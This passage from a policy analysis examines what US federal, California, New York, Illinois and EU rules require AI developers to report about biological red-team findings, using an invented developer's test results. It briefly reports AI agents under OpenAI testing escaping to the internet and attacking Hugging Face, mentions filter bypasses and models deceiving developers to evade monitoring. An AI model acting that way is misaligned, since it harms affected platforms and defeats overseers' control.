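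The order does not cover biological results. A model qualifies only on its cyber capabilities, so one that could coach a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Officials would have a qualifying model for up to 30 days and might be able to try biological questions on it, but the order does not call for this.

The administration has implemented the order largely out of public view. On August 4, 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to the framework. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers, what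 thresholds it sets or who the trusted partners are. People outside the participating companies therefore cannot tell whether the framework extends beyond the order to cover biology.

The secrecy has drawn criticism even from people who accept the case for classified tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, assess the models first, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. A biological version of the tests would need this outside check even more, because a cyber agency's expertise does not extend to virology.

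It is also unclear how voluntary the review will feel. Davis Wright Tremaine says officials might use the early-access period to extract concessions. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about their red-team results, and that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer with a worrying biological result may conclude that the government could require what it now requests.

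| | Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 (since June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory above the computing thresholds | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What officials receive | The company's own red-team results | Access to the model | Up to 30 days' access to the model |
| Biological risk | Covered by name | Covered | Not covered by the order |
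| Protection for the company's information | Section 705(d), with criminal penalties | The agreement and general federal law | Confidentiality terms in an unpublished framework |

### Proposals in Washington, and the Act's expiry date

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It too is voluntary, so it does not restore a legal duty to report biological results.

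Days later the President put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the task force's announced job as outreach to groups ranging from consumers and religious organizations to AI companies. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed closer federal oversight that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Those disclosures could help officials judge how fast capabilities might grow, which is a different question from how much a finished model can help a weapon-maker.

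Members of Congress have proposed going further. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit to an Energy Department evaluation program and give it the information it needs. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals, including H.R. 6356, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would outline frameworks for transparency and security testing. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

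The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, is the bill that bears most directly on the old reporting power, although its purpose is not to regulate AI. It would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031, and a House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would raise the maximum fine for breaching section 705(d) from $10,000 to $100,000, and raise the fine for refusing to supply information by the same amount. It would also add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense. This would make a biological reporting duty easier to defend, because a future president could present the reports as preparation for an epidemic without connecting them to military production. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to analyze AI and biotechnology, but not to collect reports from developers.

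Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a simpler amendment, would have extended the Act to 2031 without changing anything else. Congress has so far moved the expiry date only from September 30 to December 11, 2026, through the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill. The President signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act was therefore still in force in early December, but would expire within days unless Congress acted again. Lawmakers were still negotiating over spending in late November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

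Another lapse of the Defense Production Act would not immediately end the President's power to demand information. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and most recently let it lapse in October and November 2025. Under govinfo's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the official text of section 705, the power lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On a plain reading, a president could restore the biological reporting duty during those two years, even though most of the Act had expired.

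### The invented finding, then and now

Suppose the fictional developer from the first section had trained its model with more than 10^26 operations and finished its tests in mid-2024. It would have had the novice trial results showing a doubled success rate, transcripts of its experts' sessions, and a filter bypass that still worked.

The company would have had to report to Commerce. The experts' sessions were plainly red-teaming, which the order defined as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including harmful outputs. The novice trial tested whether the model lowers the barrier for people without expertise, a question named in the interim rule. A company lawyer might still have argued that the trial was a scientific experiment on a harmless task, but the argument would have been weak.

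The company's choices and the officials' questions would have determined how much of the finding Commerce received. In a minimal report, the company could have stated that its model gave novices meaningful help and that it was adding safeguards. A fuller report would have included the size of each group, so that officials could see how uncertain the doubling was. Commerce could have demanded the transcripts and details of the working bypass. If the company had asked for confidentiality, section 705(d) would have covered everything it sent.

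The order required information "on an ongoing basis" but set no deadline for reporting a new finding. The proposed rule would have set quarterly deadlines. If the experts had discovered the bypass just after the company answered one quarter's questions, the company could have waited about three months to report it, which is too long for a serious danger to the public.

In December 2026 the same company has no federal duty to report any of it. If it has an agreement with CAISI, government testers may examine the model before release and may discover the help it gives, or even the same bypass. They are unlikely to have time to repeat a trial with 100 novices, so they would probably learn of the doubling only if the company told them. Executive Order 14409 would not trigger a review of the model because of its biological capabilities. A company without an agreement could keep the trial, the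 transcripts and the working bypass to itself without breaking any federal reporting rule.

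## California's confidential channel and the New York and Illinois laws

A developer with no federal duty to report a biological result may still have duties under state law. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish part of what they learn about catastrophic risks and to send another part confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Laws with much the same design take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. But the confidential channel covers only incidents and risks from a company's own use of its models. Most types of incident count only if someone has already been hurt, so most biological red-team results don't have to be reported through the channel.

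### The dangers the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known as SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

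The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

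The law does not define "expert-level", and the term could exclude a lot. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a model such as Claude Mythos 5.1 meets that standard, since in Anthropic's judgment it helps people with basic training but cannot replace rare experts. In practice the developer decides first, because SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous.

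The law also excludes any risk from information that the public could already get, in much the same form, without using a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This matters more for biology than for the other dangers on the list, since much of what a weapon-maker needs is in journals and textbooks. A developer could argue that every fact in a worrying transcript is already in print. The best reply is that novices usually need more than a single missing fact, and a model can pick the relevant facts out of thousands of papers, fit them to the user's equipment and explain why the last attempt failed, which a library can't do. Uplift studies help settle the point because the comparison group normally has the internet. If people with the model do clearly better, the model is giving them something they didn't get from public sources.

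SB 53 does not cover specialized biological models. It applies only to models with broad training data and general output, and a protein model such as ESM3 meets neither requirement. The 2023 federal order set a lower computing threshold for specialized biological models, but SB 53 does not.

### Where a biological result goes

Companies disclose information under SB 53 by three routes. The route depends on what the company is doing with the model and whether anyone has been hurt, and very little on how hazardous the information is.

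Developers disclose most biological results publicly. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card meets this requirement. Companies run biological tests largely to decide whether and how to release a model, so the findings normally appear in this report, in summary and without whatever the company redacts for reasons such as public safety. The state does not receive a fuller version. Giving outside testers access to the model does not count as a release, so specialists can test it for weeks before the developer has to publish a report.

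Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its models, a term the law does not define. Legislators were thinking at least partly of models that circumvent oversight, which the law requires each developer's framework to address. Internal use can also create biological danger, for example if an employee misuses a version without filters or a research agent has access to laboratory equipment. But a test of how much a model would help members of the public mainly concerns release, so a company could reasonably leave it out of the summary.

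The remaining route is for critical safety incidents, which every frontier developer, large or not, must report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four kinds require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that teaches virology very well fits none of the four until somebody uses it to cause harm.

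The same limit applies in an emergency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours, but only if it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Suppose a company discovers through monitoring that a customer has coaxed a model into helping with a weapon but has not yet hurt anyone. On a plain reading, SB 53 does not require the company to tell anybody. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it, but this is one of the first cases a biosecurity reporting law could be expected to cover.

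Cal OES may therefore first learn of a dangerous biological capability from the company's website, on the same day as everyone else.

### How public assessments became confidential

The division between public and confidential reporting came out of a political bargain. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener's SB 53 was meant to turn their recommendations into law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols.

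Amendments on September 5, 2025, days before the final votes, scaled back the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped the audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, added the exclusion for publicly accessible information, and limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. They also removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures and had companies send summaries to Cal OES confidentially instead.

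That last change created the regular confidential channel. It reduced what the public would see but gave the state no more detail than the public would have had. Proposals such as that of Bowen and colleagues would give officials the full methods and results, but California's confidential document is a summary.

Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the new text. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

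A company may write more freely about how its own staff could misuse an unreleased model if rivals and attackers cannot read the report. The legislature made a related argument for confidentiality in the act, because the state constitution requires it to justify any limit on access to public records. It found that publicly disclosing incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

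### Secrecy, penalties and the federal option

Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports about internal use from unauthorized access and to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The wording resembles that of the federal classification rules, but staff don't need a clearance. The need-to-know rule covers only reports about internal use, so a report on an attack by a customer would not get this protection automatically, even if it described exactly how the customer got past the filters.

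The exemption from the California Public Records Act is wider. It covers incident reports to Cal OES, internal-use assessments and reports from employees who work on these risks, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. But if a developer volunteers its pre-release transcripts to Cal OES, they are neither an incident report nor clearly an assessment of internal use, and the agency's lawyers might have to rely on some other exemption to withhold them. A cautious company lawyer would advise against sending them, and the state would not receive the material it might most want in confidence.

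SB 53 also does not give Cal OES an express power to demand the evidence behind a summary. The law's incident form needs to include only the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The Commerce Department could have demanded far more under the Defense Production Act.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the leading developers. The penalty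 clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents.

Violations of SB 53 are harder to detect than to punish. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The press can compare a company's public report of a biological finding with its published framework, but outsiders can't do this with a quarterly summary that only a few officials may read.

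Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then satisfies the state's incident rules by complying, and violates state law if it does not. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could receive no incident reports. Companies would still owe the public reports and quarterly summaries, which come under a separate section of the act. None of the voluntary federal arrangements that replaced the 2023 order is an obvious candidate, because they cover model testing rather than incident reporting.

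### The portal's first year

Developers and members of the public file through a secure online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which appears under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, lists two kinds of confidential submission for the portal: critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments. It lists no category for a dangerous capability found in a company's testing.

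The public knows little about what Cal OES has received. Starting January 1, 2027, the agency must produce an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers will not learn which models posed a threat, as the news outlet CalMatters points out. The required report does not cover the quarterly summaries, so the public may never find out whether any of them mentioned biology.

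The best evidence about SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents comes from a hacking case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet the threshold. When the Attorney General sued in November, the complaint's caption cited unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. If a real attack on another company falls below the threshold, a biological capability seen only in laboratory tests has little chance of meeting it.

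There have also been problems with the law's public disclosures. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, which could violate the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could make this accusation because both the commitment and the assessments were supposed to be public.

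A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Under the resulting recommendations, published on November 18, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, expand incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California (2026), *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

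For biology, independent testing would probably change more than a longer list of incidents that developers must report, because it would let someone other than the developer find the danger before release. An expanded reporting duty would help only if it covered near misses and capabilities as well as injuries. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, likewise concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

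### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

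The three states barely differ on biology. New York's amended act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its wording on expert-level assistance and its exclusion for public information. They also repeat California's list of critical safety incidents, so a capability that has harmed no one is as unlikely to count as an incident in New York or Illinois as in California.

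| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Confidential reports go to | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
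| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Regular; every three months by default in the first-chamber bill |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The shorter deadline could make a great difference if a model ever contributes to an outbreak, because the report would be due 12 days sooner, but it doesn't affect test results, which never trigger the deadline.

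New York's confidentiality rules appear to contain a drafting error. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts internal-use assessments from the state's public records law if companies make them "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The drafters may have carried over the cross-reference from California's act, where the equivalent duty is in the earlier section. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, but someone requesting the records could contest it. Until legislators correct the text, companies have a reason to keep their first summaries brief.

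In other respects New York's office will be better placed than Cal OES. Large developers must pay its running costs, and it can refuse a reporting schedule it considers too slow. If it accepts a federal standard for incidents, developers must send it copies of the reports they file with the federal government, which closes a gap in California's law.

Under the first-chamber bill in Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency rules, including its own safety framework. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may forbid notes and copies. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials can ask to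 see the report, but the company may redact their copy too, so a private auditor could read biological details that the state never sees.

This is the closest any of the three laws comes to an outside check on the hazardous part of a biological result, but it checks only compliance. An auditor with no virologist on the team could confirm that the company ran the trial its framework called for and not notice that the trial was too small to detect anything. An annual audit may also come months after the model's release. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

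### Whether federal law could override the states

Congress could override all three state laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. A developer that tested a model for biological risks under a federal contract requiring secrecy could therefore argue that it need not summarize the results in its public report.

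The Trump administration wants a single federal standard. Pozza, Scott and White, of the law firm Wiley, see New York's 72-hour rule as adding to the patchwork of state laws that the administration opposes. In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Such an order can put pressure on a state, but displacing a state statute normally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

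Members of both houses have drafted such an act. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). California could argue that a duty triggered by a release or an injury does not target development, but it might well lose. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws but, in exchange, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington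 block unsafe models*, 2026).

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Preemption could still improve biosecurity if the federal replacement gave competent officials the full results before release, which no state law does. A replacement that required only public disclosure would eliminate the states' confidential channels without replacing them.

### The invented finding under state law

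Suppose the fictional developer is large and finishes its tests in December 2026. The results are the same as before, with a doubled success rate, hazardous transcripts and a working filter bypass.

If the company releases the model in California, it must publish a summary of the assessment and its results. The company could probably write that the model gives novices meaningful help with a step relevant to weapons and that it has added safeguards. It would not have to publish the group sizes, which show how uncertain the doubling is. It could not report that it had found no sign of uplift, because the law forbids materially misleading statements, and it would take a legal risk by praising its filters without qualification while knowing of a working bypass. Cal OES would not receive the transcripts or the bypass.

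If the company keeps the model for its own researchers, it publishes nothing about the finding. If it assesses the risk of an employee misusing the model, it sends Cal OES a summary of that assessment within about three months, which might include a sentence or two on the novice trial. If it shelves the model, the state may receive no report of the finding.

Suppose the company releases the model without fixing the bypass, and a customer finds it. As long as nobody is hurt, the company has no incident to report. If an attack follows and the harm is catastrophic, the company has 15 days to notify Cal OES, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if more lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York and Illinois would require reports within 72 hours. An Illinois auditor might read the unredacted assessment in 2028, more than a year after the company's experts wrote it.

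## What developers must tell the EU AI Office about biological risk

European officials can receive far more detail about biological red-team results than California officials can. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to give test scores, methods and samples of the model's output to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Act itself requires much less, so what the AI Office learns about a model depends largely on whether its developer has signed the code.

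The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. They cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The rules include three duties that people often confuse, which differ in which companies they apply to and how much those companies must disclose about biological risk.

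| | Notification | Risk management and incident reports | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 52 of the Act | Article 55 of the Act | The Code of Practice |
| Who owes it | Every developer of a model with systemic risk | Every developer of a model with systemic risk | Those that signed the Code's safety chapter |
| When | Within two weeks | Continuously, with incidents reported "without undue delay" | By the model's release in the EU, then in updates |
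| Biological content | Normally none | Incidents, and test results if the AI Office asks | Test results, methods, sample transcripts and the case for release |

### Notifying the Commission

The Act's strictest rules apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power before training, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of the total in advance, so the notification can be due before the model exists.

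The notification contains little more than the company's estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company reached it. It might include biological evidence if the company argues that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, because the company would have to support that argument with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions, as a reason for an exemption.

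### What the Act requires by itself

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55, which requires developers of these models to test them, including by documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against cyberattack.

Of the four duties, only incident reporting expressly requires developers to send anything to the AI Office. Under Article 53, developers must also keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, but they only have to hand it over "upon request". A developer could therefore discover that its model helps novices with a step towards a biological weapon, document the finding as required and not report it unless asked. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the AI Office expects "proactive reporting" from these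 companies, but the guidelines are not binding.

### The Model Report

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, turns that expectation into detailed commitments. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to assess the risk that their models enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or significantly increasing the harm they could do. Unlike California's law, the chapter sets no minimum number of casualties and does not exclude information that is already public.

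Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report with all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, the scoring and how testers drew out the model's abilities. It compares the scores with human baselines where these apply. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This is close to what Bowen and colleagues proposed, and it would prevent a company from reporting only how the model behaves with its filters on.

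The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check the company's description against what the model wrote. But five samples can easily miss a rare and dangerous answer. If 10 of 200 expert sessions produced usable hazardous advice, a random draw of five would have about a 23% chance of including any of them. The Code partly solves this by requiring companies to add any transcript that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random sample. The company still decides which transcripts are material, and officials have to suspect something before they ask for more.

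Besides the evidence, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risk acceptable and how much safety margin it allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, how it decided to proceed, and the limitations of its safeguards. Officials can later hold the company to these statements. For example, if the company writes that a model is safe because novices cannot get past its filters, a working bypass would refute that argument.

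Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than a comparable model that has already been through the process or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. Signatories attach any available reports from these evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer could apparently leave out a report that its contract with the testing firm keeps secret.

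The full Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may have no time to study it before release. A company can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results, so officials may not have those for up to three weeks after release.

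Companies update the report when something materially undermines their reasoning, such as a new capability or a "near miss" (a serious incident that could have happened but did not). They send each update within five business days of approving it. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They also send an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behavior have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a comparable model.

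### If a government classifies the finding first

Measure 7.7 of the Code requires signatories to send Model Reports without redactions, "unless they are required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The exception is not limited to European laws, so it also covers redactions required by US classification rules. This matters because most of the leading developers are American.

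How much a company can leave out under the exception depends on who produced the finding. US officials normally cannot classify a novice trial that a company paid for and ran itself, so no national security law requires a redaction and the company must send the AI Office everything. If a US agency paid for the trial, or the agency's own staff discovered the danger, the agency could classify the finding before the Model Report is due. Company scientists with clearances would then break the law by sharing the finding with the AI Office, so the report would omit it, even though it might be the most serious result.

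If the agency classified only its own copy of a company's report, the AI Office would normally still be entitled to the original, although a company with government contracts might hesitate to send it. An ordinary secrecy clause in an agreement with CAISI, the US body that tests models, would not justify redacting the company's own results, because the clause is part of a contract rather than a national security law. But if CAISI acted as an outside evaluator, the company could cite the clause as a reason to leave out CAISI's report.

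Measure 7.7 does not require a company to name the law behind a redaction, describe what it removed or provide a substitute. The best remedy in the Code is a testing method it suggests, "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which replace secret tasks with unclassified ones. A company could run such a test and report the results in full.

If the EU AI Office receives the Model Report before the US classifies a finding in it, the classification does not bind the European officials who hold the report. A US agency that wants to keep a finding from foreign governments therefore has a reason to classify it before the model's European release. Confidential reporting does not create this conflict, because a company can normally give the same unclassified results to US and European officials.

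### Deadlines after a biological incident

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents but sets no fixed deadline for those involving general-purpose models. The Code does. In a biological case, the relevant deadline for the first report would depend on what had happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
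- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment

The reporting period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, not when the first person falls ill. Investigators might need months to trace an outbreak to one person and then to that person's conversations with a chatbot. But the company cannot wait for proof, because it must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed.

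Under the Code, a single death is enough to trigger a report, whereas California's category for biological harm requires a catastrophe. Developers must also report the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt, which helps biosecurity because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. But the Code allows 10 days to report a death, much longer than New York's 72-hour deadline.

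The company's first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed, so it could be as hazardous as the original transcripts. The Code (Samwald et al.) allows redactions to incident reports only where other EU law requires them. An American company that held classified information about an attack would have to choose between following the Code and obeying US criminal law, and would almost certainly obey US law.

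Near misses have no such deadline. If a customer gets a model to help with a weapon but is caught before using it, the company owes no incident report because nobody has been harmed. It would have to update its Model Report if this materially undermined its case for the model's safety, but only "within a reasonable amount of time". That is slow for a live threat, though it is more than California requires.

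The Commission can also ask developers about incidents on its own initiative. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. News coverage of those incidents focused on hacking rather than biology.

### Who has signed, and what others must do

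The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant here. Meta and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, were not on the list. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

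A developer that has not signed the Code is still bound by Articles 52 and 55 if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. It must show the European Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code, and warns that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models. But such a company has not promised to send five random samples from each test or to update a report every six months. Officials may have to ask for each piece of biological evidence, so they need some idea of what exists.

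On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers do not have to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act until August 2, 2027.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the duties in Articles 52 and 55 unchanged, but it rewrote the paragraph on how officials assess codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission has therefore lost its most direct way of extending the Model Report to companies that refuse to sign the code.

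### Specialized biological models

These duties apply only to "general-purpose" models, and the models with the most biological knowledge may not qualify. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines use a simpler test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

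The largest version of the protein model ESM3 meets the first half of that test, with about ten times the required computing power, but it produces protein sequences rather than sentences. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that this leaves a dangerous gap. She says chatbots mainly help more people attempt a biological attack, while specialized models could make an attack far more destructive. The Code lists both dangers.

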